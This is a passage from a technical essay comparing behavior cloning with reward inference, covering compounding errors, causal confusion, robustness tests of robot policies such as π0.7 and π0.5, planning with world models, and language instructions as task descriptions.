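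Small errors can grow quickly, as a simplified version of one of the paper's examples shows. A machine's deviation from its target is $x_t$, and at the next step it is $\xi \cdot 1.1\,x_t + u_t$, where $u_t$ is the policy's correction and $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The expert never leaves the target, so the policy can't learn the sign of $\xi$ from the demonstrations. Close to the target, any smooth policy is approximately $u_t = kx_t$ for some number $k$. The deviation then grows by a factor of $|k+1.1|$ or $|k-1.1|$ per step, and no $k$ brings both below 1.1. Setting $k=-1.1$ removes the deviation in one step if $\xi=+1$, but multiplies it by 2.2 at each step if $\xi=-1$, turning an error of 0.01 into more than 0.5 within five steps.

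This machine is unstable, so exponential growth is perhaps no surprise. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can also grow exponentially in systems that settle down when left alone, even with a smooth, deterministic expert. For some of these problems, the copier's error grows at least as fast as $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling, or by a factor of about 130 over 100 steps. For unstable systems with enough dimensions, the factor is $2^T$, and no algorithm that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid it.

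The $1.05^T$ result assumes that the copier's policy is smooth, depends only on the present state, and has the same randomness, if any, in every state. It also assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics and that the demonstrations cover only a narrow set of states. Current robot policies break several of these assumptions. Many use diffusion, which produces an action by refining random noise, and nearly all use action chunking, which predicts a series of actions from one observation. Both did better than plain cloning on Simchowitz and colleagues' hard test system, and chunking avoided the exponential growth.

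Lazzati and colleagues traced part of the benefit of chunking to its use of older observations. The state a policy saw $k$ steps ago contains fewer accumulated errors than the current one. In a smooth, deterministic setting where an ordinary copier's error can grow as $2^T$, they proved that the delay limits the growth to about $(k+1)^{T/k}$, provided the policy predicts the expert's actions well $k$ steps ahead. For $T=100$ and $k=50$, this is 2,601, compared with about $10^{30}$ without the delay. On 90 simulated tasks, the success rate was 69 percent for policies that acted on the latest observation and 94 percent for those that acted on a delayed one, though part of that gain came from handling pauses like the one at the drawer.

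Another option is to round actions to a finite set. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, proved that if a policy picks from the rounded actions and is trained with log loss, the rounding error grows only polynomially with the horizon, provided the dynamics are stable and the policy satisfies a smoothness condition.

The worst cases also seem to be a poor guide to typical ones. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding errors played a significant role only with the smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations. For agents built on language models, the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent errors at each step as a useful null model that the evidence has not confirmed. Long runs tend either to succeed or to fail completely, and nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen.

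All of these results concern a copier in the environment where it trained, and they don't favor reward inference itself. The $1.05^T$ bound also applies to inverse reinforcement learning, and even to a learner that has the true reward, if the learner doesn't know the dynamics and can't practice. Re-optimization avoids the drift because it has a model of the environment or can experiment in it. DAgger shows that a copier with more access can also correct its errors.

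### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so it can't prompt the network to start braking. An identical network with the dashboard masked out attends to pedestrians instead and drives well.

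More information therefore made the policy worse, and the usual check on held-out recordings would not have revealed the problem. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, where networks given the car's recent path predicted the recorded actions better than networks without it, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies the previous action as the likely cause in such cases. Drivers continue what they were just doing most of the time, so a network can score well by repeating the previous action.

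To find the right cues, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. They then searched for the best subset to leave visible, either by asking the expert what to do in states where different subsets led to different actions, or by running the network with each subset and recording how much reward it earned. The first method needs new answers from the expert and the second needs rewards, and the recordings contain neither.

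Varied demonstrations can sometimes replace these experiments, but only if the cue and the cause don't always appear together in them. Recordings from a thousand roads would not help with the brake light, because the light follows the brake on every road, but a few recordings from cars with a broken light might. Learned rewards can confuse cue and cause in the same way. The bad reward in the grid gave credit for moving east, which only happened to coincide with getting closer to the goal.

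### A new environment as a new input

Now suppose that the demonstrations come from many environments. Let $x$ stand for whatever the policy's input reveals about the present one, such as a map, a camera image or the results of recent actions. Let $\pi^*_e$ be the expert's policy in environment $e$. With enough data and a flexible enough network, behavior cloning approaches

$$\pi(a \mid s, x) = \sum_e P(e \mid s, x)\,\pi^*_e(a \mid s).$$

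A network trained to copy experts in many environments learns to output an average of what the experts do in all the environments that fit its input, weighted by how likely each environment is in the training data. If the input identifies the environment, the average is that environment's expert policy, and the network has learned a function from environments to behavior.

The copier with the map, in the last row of the table for the blocked route, is an example. A wall across the short route changes the grid's dynamics, but for this copier it only changes the map. We can make this exact by counting the map as part of the state. All the grids then form one large environment, in which each run starts by drawing a map. The log-loss theorem applies unchanged to that environment, so the copier's average shortfall is still at most $D$. That average includes maps that appeared in no demonstration,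 provided they come from the same distribution as the training maps.

Treating the map as part of a run's starting state also helps reward inference. Skalse and Abate's guarantee for recovered rewards covers only changes in where runs begin, and a new map now counts as such a change.

The theorem still requires a network that can represent the expert's behavior on every map. The six-square grid has seven places where a wall can stand, which makes 128 arrangements, and a network could memorize the right moves for all of them. An eight-by-eight grid has 112 such places and about $5 \times 10^{33}$ arrangements, which is too many to memorize, so a copier that does well on new maps of that size must have learned something like a method for finding routes.

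*Value Iteration Networks* (2016) built a planning method into the network, which repeatedly updates an estimated value for every square and action before choosing a move. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) notes that the original training was supervised and used routes from a planning algorithm, so it was imitation. In a separate test with reinforcement learning, value iteration networks did better on unseen random maps than standard convolutional networks. An imitator of this type carries out much of the re-optimization within its own policy, so copying and planning are less distinct than the old argument assumed.

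Evidence about the environment can come from text as well as images. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) reports that policies trained using written descriptions of how things in a game behave can play unfamiliar games. Other properties, such as a car's weight or tire grip, show only in how the car responds. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) explains how a policy can infer them from a window of recent observations and actions, and a single policy in that work raced 100 vehicles it had never driven. The result shows that a policy can adapt to hidden dynamics, but it doesn't show that imitation would teach a policy to do so, because this one learned by reinforcement.

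### Changes that the input or the training data miss

Now suppose the copier no longer has the map, although the demonstrators could see the walls. The short route was open in nine of every ten training grids, and the long route was always open. By the formula above, the copier goes east from the starting square with probability 0.9 and south with probability 0.1. If the short route is blocked, it bumps into the wall until it chooses south, and it reaches the goal within ten steps in only about 52 percent of runs.

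A policy that remembered its last move could do much better. After one bump it would turn south and earn 5, 1 less than with the map. But the demonstrators saw the walls and never bumped into one, so no demonstration shows what to do after a bump. Demonstrators could teach this by imitation only if they had the same restricted view as the copier.

Memory also brings back the copycat problem. Lazzati and colleagues report that robot policies that take in a full history usually perform very poorly. They attribute this to the amount of data needed, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. So although a history could reveal a hidden change, behavior cloning handles it badly, at least when demonstrations are few.

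Re-optimization does not solve the hidden-wall problem either, because a planner with the intended reward and the old map also goes east. The planner does better only if someone gives it the new map or lets it explore, and a fair comparison would give the copier the new map too.

The old argument is stronger when the change is visible but unlike anything in training. Suppose some squares of the grid are now thin ice, and the run ends if the agent steps on one. A planner that has the reward and a correct description of the ice can work out a safe route without any examples. A copier trained only on walls has no demonstrations from which to learn what ice does, even if the map marks every icy square. The log-loss theorem does not cover this case, because it applies only to maps from the training distribution. Even for those maps, it limits only the average loss, so a $D$ of 0.06 is compatible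 with complete failure on a type of map that makes up less than about 0.2 percent of the total.

Training on more varied data widens the range of situations a policy covers. *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning* (Wang, 2025) bounds the gap between a policy's performance on its training data and on new data. One term in the bound quantifies memorization by measuring how much the trained parameters reveal about the particular demonstrations. Wang recommends collecting more diverse situations and more varied actions for the same situation. The bound doesn't specify how many kitchens a robot must train in before it can work in a new one.

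We can't tell from most of the older experiments either. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) point out that common imitation benchmarks test a policy under the same conditions it trained in. In the simulated ant and humanoid tasks, the input doesn't include limb length, because the body is always the same. The imitation policy that failed on Fu and colleagues' disabled ant had also trained on only one body.

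Gavenski and Rodrigues built Labyrinth, a set of mazes in which no test maze appears in training. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is and loses time, as in the blocked-route example. Researchers can also vary the start and the goal. If the route always ran from the lower left to the upper right, a copier could do better by favoring "up" and "right" without looking at the walls.

The premise that copied policies are fragile holds for a policy trained in one environment whenever a change blocks what it habitually does, because demonstrations from one place don't show whether an action is a habit or a response to the surroundings. Theory doesn't settle whether a policy trained in thousands of environments would also fail. That depends on what its input reveals and how many changes of that kind its training included, so researchers have to measure it case by case.

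## Tests of imitation-trained robot policies in changed conditions

Robotics is a natural field for measuring how fragile copied policies are, because a robot's dynamics change in practice. A heavier arm responds differently to the same motor command, and a longer one may need a different grip. Most general-purpose robot policies are now vision-language-action models. To build one, developers take a network already trained on images and text and train it further on recorded robot runs to predict the next movements from camera images and a written instruction.

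Researchers test several kinds of change, which bear on the old argument in different ways. New lighting or a moved camera changes the policy's observations but not the dynamics. A new object layout or starting position puts the robot in unfamiliar states. A new robot body changes the dynamics themselves. A new combination of skills changes the task, whereas the stability premise requires the task to stay the same. Failure on a new combination shows a limit of imitation, but not that an old reward would have carried over.

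### How π0.7 learns from good and bad runs

The company Physical Intelligence presented π0.7, a robot policy with about 5 billion parameters, in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, give its training objective as maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right].$$

This is the average log-probability that the policy gives to the recorded series of actions $a$, given recent observations $o$ and a context $C$. The part of the network that outputs continuous movements maximizes an approximation to it. π0.7 therefore learns by behavior cloning with action chunking. It predicts 50 movements at a time, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the next prediction.

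The new part of π0.7 is its context. Earlier models from the company received only a short description of the task, but the prompt for π0.7 can also name the current subtask, such as "pick up the peeler", and include subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate model generates these images while the robot works. Three other entries describe how well the run goes: its length in time steps, a quality grade from 1 to 5, and a label for whether the robot is making a mistake. People assigned the grades and marked the mistakes. Training leaves out parts of the prompt at random, so the policy can run with any subset.

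The labels let the company train the policy on clumsy runs as well as careful ones. The policy would otherwise average over the two, but the labels let it learn from both and produce the careful kind on request. During tests, the operators always asked for quality 5, no mistakes, and a run about as short as the fastest 15 percent on record for that task.

Ai and colleagues ranked demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30, 50 and 80 percent and on all of them, with and without labels. The models trained with labels kept improving as lower-ranked demonstrations were added, while those trained without labels could get worse.

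### Unfamiliar rooms, robots and appliances

The researchers tested π0.7 and its predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6, in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. They set 14 scenarios, each a sequence of three to six instructions such as tidying items or cleaning up a spill, and counted how many instructions the robot followed. π0.7 did much better than its two predecessors. Across all the experiments, Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60 to 80 percent for unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot, and often above 90 percent for familiar tasks.

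The test with a new body comes closest to the case that Russell had in mind. Most of the company's folding data came from a light two-armed robot. The researchers had π0.7 fold shirts on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier. They had collected no laundry data for these arms. The policy succeeded in 80 percent of trials. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, controlled them remotely for three trials each and succeeded in 80.6 percent. The operators completed slightly more of the task on average, 90.9 percent compared with 85.6 percent for the policy.

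There were too few trials to distinguish the two success rates, and the operators had no practice runs. The policy's movements are more informative. On the light robot, people often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the heavy arms, π0.7 grasped the cloth vertically, which suits their reach and position better, so it did more than replay the demonstrated motion. Unlike the imitation policy on Fu and colleagues' disabled ant, π0.7 had trained on many robot bodies, including the UR5e arms doing other jobs. The 80 percent success rate also depended on generated subgoal images, which considerably improved folding on the new arms.

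New appliances were harder for π0.7. The robot data contained no examples of loading an air fryer, emptying one or toasting a bagel, though similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in other groups' datasets. According to Ai and colleagues, asking for the whole task at once would not have worked, so a person talked the robot through it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained a second model on those instructions to replace the person, and it did about as well across five tasks. In these tests, π0.7 generalized to single steps, but a person supplied the plan.

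Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is too large for them to determine which tasks are truly unseen, since a related skill may appear under another label. They did find evidence that variety in the data matters. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data substantially reduced performance on short new tasks, much more than removing a random fifth did.

Google DeepMind makes similar claims about its models, based on its own tests. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) announced a July release that can control a whole humanoid. A smaller version adapts to new two-armed robots within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples, which is quick retraining rather than transfer without new data. Google DeepMind's product description, *Gemini Robotics 2*, adds that the main model can complete tasks outside its training. In *Gemini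 Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) presented a November successor as more dexterous and reliable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes it as able to control robots of any shape or size and adapt to unexpected tasks. These announcements are evidence that such transfer happens, but they don't show how often, because none gives a success rate.

### Quality labels as a hidden reward

π0.7 has no reward function in its training objective, but rewards enter in two other ways. Its data include runs by π*0.6, an earlier model that Physical Intelligence had improved by reinforcement learning. Ai and colleagues call this a kind of distillation. The single general policy matched the specialists that reinforcement learning had produced for making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and it completed more of the hardest laundry and of the boxes per hour. Imitation can therefore copy the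 results of optimizing a reward, but someone has to do the optimizing first.

The quality grade is the other way. Suppose the network fits its data exactly, and let $q$ be the grade. By Bayes' rule,

$$\pi(a \mid o, q{=}5) = \pi(a \mid o)\,\frac{P(q{=}5 \mid o, a)}{P(q{=}5 \mid o)}.$$

Asking for quality 5 weights the ordinary probability of each action by the chance that a run containing it earned a 5. Suppose half the recorded runs pick up a shirt by the collar and half by the hem, and 60 percent of the collar runs earned a 5 but only 20 percent of the hem runs did. A policy asked for a 5 then chooses the collar 75 percent of the time.

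For dexterous tasks, the researchers strengthened this effect with classifier-free guidance. The system computes its prediction with and without the labels, then pushes the action further in the direction the labels move it. A weight $\beta$, which they set between 1.3 and 2.2, determines how far. Guidance is a mild form of optimization against a human score, since it roughly raises the grade's factor in the formula to the power $1+\beta$. In the shirt example, a $\beta$ of 1.7 raises the share of collar grasps from 75 to about 95 percent.

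People supplied the grades directly, whereas the reward in the old argument had to be inferred from behavior. The policy also only shifts probability among the kinds of behavior it has learned and doesn't search for new actions that would score well, which limits how far it can exploit errors in the grades. But the accuracy premise still applies in a weaker form, because whatever earned a 5 in the training kitchens also has to be good work in a new one.

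Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the labels and another without any of the robots' own runs. Both did worse than the full model on the familiar espresso, laundry and box tasks, especially in successes per hour. We don't have the same comparison for the new kitchens or the UR5e arms, so we can't tell how much of the generalization depends on scores and reward-trained agents and how much on the variety of the demonstrations.

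### Modest changes to a simulated table

Results from simulation are much less favorable to imitation. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects, usually on a table. Developers normally fine-tune their models on LIBERO's demonstrations before testing them on its tasks, and many models score about 95 percent. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while changing the tasks along seven dimensions, one at a time. Modest changes to the camera or the arm's starting pose reduced some models' success rates from about 95 percent to below 30.

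Higham, Izzo and colleagues later tested π0.5 under the same changes (*Is Success All You Need?*, 2026). The table gives success rates in percent. The first two columns come from Fei and colleagues, and the last is the average of Higham and colleagues' results over LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 97 | 98 |
| Background | 79 | 92 | 96 |
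| Lighting | 80 | 86 | 96 |
| Wording of the instruction | 61 | 82 | 87 |
| Objects added or moved | 70 | 77 | 88 |
| Camera position | 16 | 60 | 69 |
| Arm's starting pose | 7 | 37 | 80 |

The last row matters to the theory because Skalse and Abate's guarantee for recovered rewards covers changes in where runs begin. π0 almost always failed under that change. An inferred reward would have remained valid, though someone would still have had to compute a policy from it.

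Even the mild losses in the wording row may be misleading. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success dropped to nearly zero, because the policies tended to carry out the original task. This is another case of causal confusion, since if every training scene comes with a single instruction, the image alone predicts the right action and the network can learn to imitate the demonstrations without using the text. π0.7 did better on a similar test, in which Ai and colleagues asked it to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin, the reverse of its training data.

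Reinforcement learning in the original setting didn't help. RIPT-VLA, which was trained this way, scored 37 percent with a changed starting pose and 58 percent with a changed camera, almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT. The old argument for inferring rewards doesn't predict that such training would help, since it recommends re-optimizing after the change. A policy that has optimized a reward only in the old environment can be as tied to that environment as one trained by imitation.

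In a larger study, *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in November under 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, for a total of 93,800 simulated runs. π0.5 again did best, but its success rate fell from 97.0 percent to an average of 62.7 percent. The models kept only about a third of their normal success rate when something blocked part of the camera's view, and 39 percent of it when the reported position of the gripper was wrong. They kept 70 percent when the objects' physical behavior changed, which is a change of dynamics in the strictest sense. Delayed commands also change what an action leads to, and under them the models kept only 48 percent.

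Many of these failures don't support inferring rewards, because the same bad inputs would also mislead a planner, as the old map did in the grid with the hidden wall. The size of some losses is also hard to interpret. One model kept about 68 percent of its success whether the motion blur was mild, medium or strong, so part of its loss seems to depend little on the strength of the blur.

### The model, the fine-tuning or the change

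One family of policies can fold shirts on an unfamiliar robot yet fail when a simulated arm starts in a different pose, partly because the models differ. Higham and colleagues tested versions of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT that were each fine-tuned on all four LIBERO task groups together. When they changed the starting pose in the group that tests spatial relations, π0.5 succeeded in 84.9 percent of trials and OpenVLA-OFT in 21.1 percent. Narrow fine-tuning therefore doesn't always produce a brittle policy. Fei and colleagues found that models with more diverse training were more robust, as were models with a camera on the robot's wrist.

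Success rates also don't capture the full decline in performance. With a moved camera, π0.5's successful runs on the spatial tasks took about a fifth longer and were about a quarter jerkier than usual. In one of these runs, the robot dropped a bowl and had to pick it up again.

The fine-tuning data probably matter too, though none of these studies tested π0.5 on the same changes before and after fine-tuning. LIBERO's demonstrations show each target object in nearly the same place, so a policy can reproduce them by learning to reach for either the object or its usual location. Fei and colleagues saw the effect in several models, which handled extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target had moved. π0.7 was not fine-tuned for the tasks it was tested on, which may have kept it from learning such habits.

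Results depend most clearly on the kind and size of the change. Higham and colleagues tested π0.5 on LIBERO's object-handling tasks with the standard layout changes, and its success rate was 90.3 percent. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) used six tasks from the same group but moved the objects much further, with other objects now near the target's old position. π0.5 succeeded in 1.7 percent of these runs, and it often grasped whatever stood where the target used to be.

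Zhang and colleagues also tested whether π0.5 could do two learned tasks in a row. After training on LIBERO's single tasks, π0.5 completed 95.8 percent of them. The researchers then combined these tasks into five pairs, such as putting one mug on the left plate and then another on the right. A vision-language model switched the instruction as soon as the first task was done, so π0.5 received only familiar wording. It scored 4 percent or less on four pairs and 44 percent on the fifth, in which the robot had to put a bowl in a drawer and then close the drawer. Typically it finished the first task and stopped moving. The demonstrations end at that point, so none of them shows how to get from one finished task to the start of the next. The drawer pair may have been easier because the gripper was already close to the drawer.

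π0.7's successes with new combinations don't contradict this result. On long new tasks, it had step-by-step coaching and far broader data, and nobody has reported its score on these pairs.

### A comparison with planning

World Action Planner is itself a form of re-optimization. It contains a world model, a network that predicts video of what would follow from a given movement. A vision-language model proposes a movement, looks at the predicted video, corrects obvious problems such as a collision, and picks the best of several nearby alternatives. A small cloned policy still does the grasping in the tests with pairs and moved objects. The success rates, in percent, are far above those of imitation alone:

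| Method | Pairs of tasks | Moved objects | New task on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 9.6 | 1.7 | 0 |
| SAILOR, searching near a cloned policy's actions | 16.4 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Vision-language model without predicted video | 42.0 | 37.7 | 10 |
| World Action Planner | 72.0 | 82.0 | 65 |

The test with moved objects is the most relevant to the old argument for inferring rewards, because the task stayed the same while its surroundings changed. Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned the planner's world model and grasping policy only on demonstrations from the original layout. For the real-robot test, which involved putting a can into a basket, they trained the world model on ten failed attempts and no successful ones. A world model can learn the dynamics from failures, but a policy that imitates them learns to fail, so π0.5's zero on this test is partly a result of the test's design.

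Their theoretical analysis explains when planning should have the advantage. Take a set of $|C|$ tasks with shared dynamics and different, known rewards, and let $K$ be the number of training runs. The planner's shortfall falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$ for every task, however many tasks there are. For any imitator, there are cases in which the average shortfall is at least of order

$$\min\{H,\; H|S||C|/K\},$$

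where $H$ is the number of steps in a run and $|S|$ the number of states. Every exploratory step teaches the planner about dynamics that all the tasks share, but a demonstration directly teaches the imitator only about its own task. This advantage appears only when there are many tasks, and it depends on knowing the rewards. A planner that has to estimate each task's reward separately pays the same penalty as the imitator. That condition is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which usually has to estimate the reward from the task's own demonstrations.

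None of the studies in this section re-optimized a reward that an algorithm had inferred from demonstrations. SAILOR could have come closest, since it normally uses a reward model trained for the task. Zhang and colleagues had no such model, so they gave SAILOR the same vision-language judge and world model that their own planner used. It still succeeded only 3.7 percent of the time when objects were moved. Its search stayed near the copied actions, which aimed at the wrong place, so good scores were of little use.

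The experiments compare imitation-trained policies with a planner whose goal came from a written instruction. The instruction to put the soup in the basket still applied after the soup had moved, and the vision-language model could check each predicted video against it without anyone inferring a reward.

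## Instructions in ordinary language as a description of a task

When Zhang and colleagues moved the objects, a written sentence described the task, the role Ng and Russell had given to a reward function. So perhaps a task does need a description separate from any policy, but a sentence is a better description than a reward function.

### What a sentence leaves to its reader

By Ng and Russell's standard of succinctness, "Put the cups away" is a much better description of the task than a reward function. The instruction has 17 characters, while a reward function has to score every state of the kitchen and, if it works from camera images, also needs some way to recognize cups and cupboards.

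An instruction to put away the cups is also much less complete than a reward function. It doesn't specify which cups, where they go, or what to do if somebody is still drinking from one. A reward function settles all of this, though not always well, because it gives every outcome a number. A planner can also use the numbers to make trade-offs. Suppose a robot can put away two of three cups safely, or try for all three with a 10 percent chance of breaking one. If each cup put away earns 1 point and each broken cup loses 5, the risky plan is better, because it averages 2.4 points and the safe plan earns 2. If a broken cup loses 20, the safe plan is better, because the risky plan averages only 0.9. The instruction contains no such weights, so whoever or whatever interprets it has to supply them.

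Filling in the details that an instruction leaves out takes a lot of knowledge about kitchens and people. The main objection to calling the instruction a portable description is that it is short because the interpreter supplies most of its meaning. A complete description of the task would have to include the interpreter, and a network the size of π0.7 takes up about 10 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the instruction works in a new kitchen, that is because the pretrained model had already learned enough about kitchens. The instruction is not portable to a policy that ignores instructions, as some fine-tuned robot policies do.

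Defenders of instructions can reply that rewards also rely on knowledge they don't contain. "Checkmate the opponent" is a short reward only for someone who already knows the rules of chess. The two numbers in the grid were enough because the agent could tell which square was the goal. A reward computed from a network's learned features depends on what those features respond to, and the network learns those features from training data, just as a language model learns the meaning of "cup."

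I think the reply succeeds for rewards that score images or text, which include most learned rewards of current interest.

It is weaker for rewards based on quantities anyone can measure, such as lap time or energy use. These rewards give the same score whichever agent uses them, whereas the meaning of an instruction can change when a company replaces the model that interprets it.

### Cups in a different kitchen

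Suppose all the demonstrations come from a kitchen where three clean cups stand on the counter and people put them in the cupboard. The policy is then used in a new kitchen with two clean cups, a dirty cup and a dishwasher, where people want the dirty cup in the dishwasher. Let the intended reward be 1 point for each cup in its proper place and −2 for a dirty cup in the cupboard. In the old kitchen, "put the cups away" could mean "put every cup in the cupboard" or "put every cup where it belongs" without any difference in behavior. In the new kitchen, a policy that followed the first reading would put the dirty cup in the cupboard, while one that followed the second would put it in the dishwasher.

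| Description of the task | How the system interprets it | Old kitchen | New kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the cups away" | Every cup goes in the cupboard | 3 | 0 |
| "Put the cups away" | Every cup goes where it belongs | 3 | 3 |
| 1 point per cup in the cupboard | A detector finds cups and cupboards | 3 | 0 |
| 1 point per cup where it belongs | A network that knows kitchens judges what belongs where | 3 | 3 |

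These scores depend on whether the system knows that dirty cups don't go in cupboards, not on the form of the task description. A perfect planner rewarded for putting cups in the cupboard would still put the dirty cup there.

The forms do differ when the system is unsure. A system that reads the sentence can notice that it doesn't say what to do about the dirty cup, and ask. A planner that assumes its reward is correct has no reason to ask, because the reward already gives the dirty cup a score.

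### Rewards and policies in unfamiliar houses

Two years after the maze experiment, its lead author tested the old argument with language. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) trained one network to turn a command into a reward and another to turn the same command into actions, then tried both in houses not used in training.

The 1,413 tasks were set in simulated houses with 76 layouts. Commands took the form "go to X" or "move X to Y". The researchers left out step-by-step directions, which would have given away the route. The agent saw four small images, one for each direction, in which the simulator had already labeled the objects. Training used 1,004 of the tasks. Of the rest, 236 were new tasks in the same houses and 173 were in new houses.

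The reward network learned by maximum causal entropy IRL from ten demonstrations per task. At each step, the algorithm computed the best policy under the current reward, compared the places that policy visited with those the demonstrators visited, and adjusted the reward to reduce the difference. The algorithm required a full map of each training house. The policy network had nearly the same design and learned by behavior cloning from the exact action probabilities of the best policy. The table gives success rates in percent.

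| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| Learned reward, exact planning | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Learned reward, trial and error | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Learned reward, trial and error with hints | 12.9 | 14.1 | 14.9 |
| Reward fitted to the true scores, exact planning | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

In new houses, exact planning with the learned reward succeeded more than four times as often as the cloned policy. On tasks that involved moving an object, it succeeded 32.1 percent of the time and the policy never did. But the planner had a complete map of each new house, while the policy had only the images. When the researchers replaced the planner with a standard trial-and-error algorithm, the advantage disappeared, because random exploration almost never reached the goal. Potential shaping helped a little, but computing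 it also required the map.

Part of the problem was the learned reward. With the same hints, a reward fitted to the true scores reached 57.5 percent in new houses. Fu and colleagues suggest that the rewards from IRL contained small, spurious bumps. An exact planner can ignore these in favor of the large reward at the goal, but a learner that hasn't yet found the goal may be drawn to them. The learned rewards also often gave credit for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down.

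The experiment supports inferring a reward when a map of the new environment is available. It is weaker evidence about pretrained policies. Both networks received words as arbitrary codes, so anything they learned about "cup" came from about a thousand tasks. The cloned policy failed on most of its training tasks too. Some later work combined the two approaches. Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, trained a language-conditioned policy and reward together and beat several baselines on an image-based navigation dataset.

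### Telling an agent what to do or what is valuable

Sentences can also describe a reward directly. "Put that cup in the dishwasher" is about what to do, while "dirty cups make the cupboard smell" is about what matters. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) calls the first kind instructions and the second kind descriptions, and studies when each is more useful.

Their setting was a game about picking mushrooms, which come in three colors and three textures. Green is worth 2 points, blue −2, spotted 1 and striped −1, while red and solid are worth nothing. A tourist visits one or more patches of three mushrooms and picks one from each. A guide sees only the first patch and may give one piece of advice. If the tourist will visit $H$ patches, the most helpful advice maximizes

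$$\frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}},$$

where $U_{\text{present}}$ is the average reward in the patch the guide can see and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average reward in a random later patch.

Suppose the first patch holds a spotted, a solid and a striped red mushroom. A tourist told "Take the spotted red one" earns 1 point there, but an average of only 0.25 in each later patch, because two thirds of patches have no spotted red mushroom and the tourist then picks at random. A tourist told "Green is worth 2" has to pick at random in the first patch, which averages 0 points, but earns about 1.3 in each later one. The instruction is better for a single patch, but over three patches the tourist earns about 2.6 points with the description and 1.5 with the instruction.

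People gave advice in much this way in an online experiment, where 99 participants produced 2,772 pieces of advice for tourists visiting one, two or four patches. They preferred instructions when the tourist would visit only one patch and descriptions otherwise. An instruction specifies part of a policy and a description specifies part of a reward, so this choice is a small-scale version of the old argument over whether to learn policies or infer rewards.

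Sumers and colleagues also compared ways of interpreting the advice. A listener who took it literally earned an average of 0.79 in a later patch. A listener who treated it as evidence about the guide's reward, and also estimated how far ahead the guide was thinking, earned 0.94. All of the improvement came from instructions. A tourist told to take the spotted red mushroom can infer that spots are probably good, and this kind of inference raised the average by 0.42 points per instruction. So inferring a reward from an instruction can make the instruction useful in more situations.

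For descriptions, the same reasoning lowered the average by 0.07. The listener expected guides to exaggerate whenever that would improve the tourist's choices, but participants nearly always gave the true values. So a wrong assumption about how people express their preferences does some harm here, as in IRL from demonstrations.

The game leaves out most of what made the house tasks hard. Each choice takes one step, so there is nothing to plan, and the listener knows what every word means. The game shows that information about rewards generalizes better than information about actions when optimization is easy, but not that an agent needs a separate reward function, because a pretrained policy might infer the same thing about spots from the instruction alone.

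### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent in a grid told to "always move in the same direction". The instruction is clear, but if the state is just the agent's position, no Markov reward makes all the policies that follow it, and only those, optimal. As with the two rooms where an agent had to turn the same way, the reward at a square can't depend on what the agent does elsewhere.

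Such tasks also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward could make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward. Sets of very different policies were the hardest to express. More of the sets had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies only had to beat all the others and didn't have to be equally good.

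There are ways around the limit. If the state includes the agent's first direction, penalizing every departure from that direction is enough. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards, kept separate instead of added together, can characterize any set of deterministic policies. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that one of the original counterexamples requires a reward to distinguish two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches, so nobody watching the agent could tell them apart.

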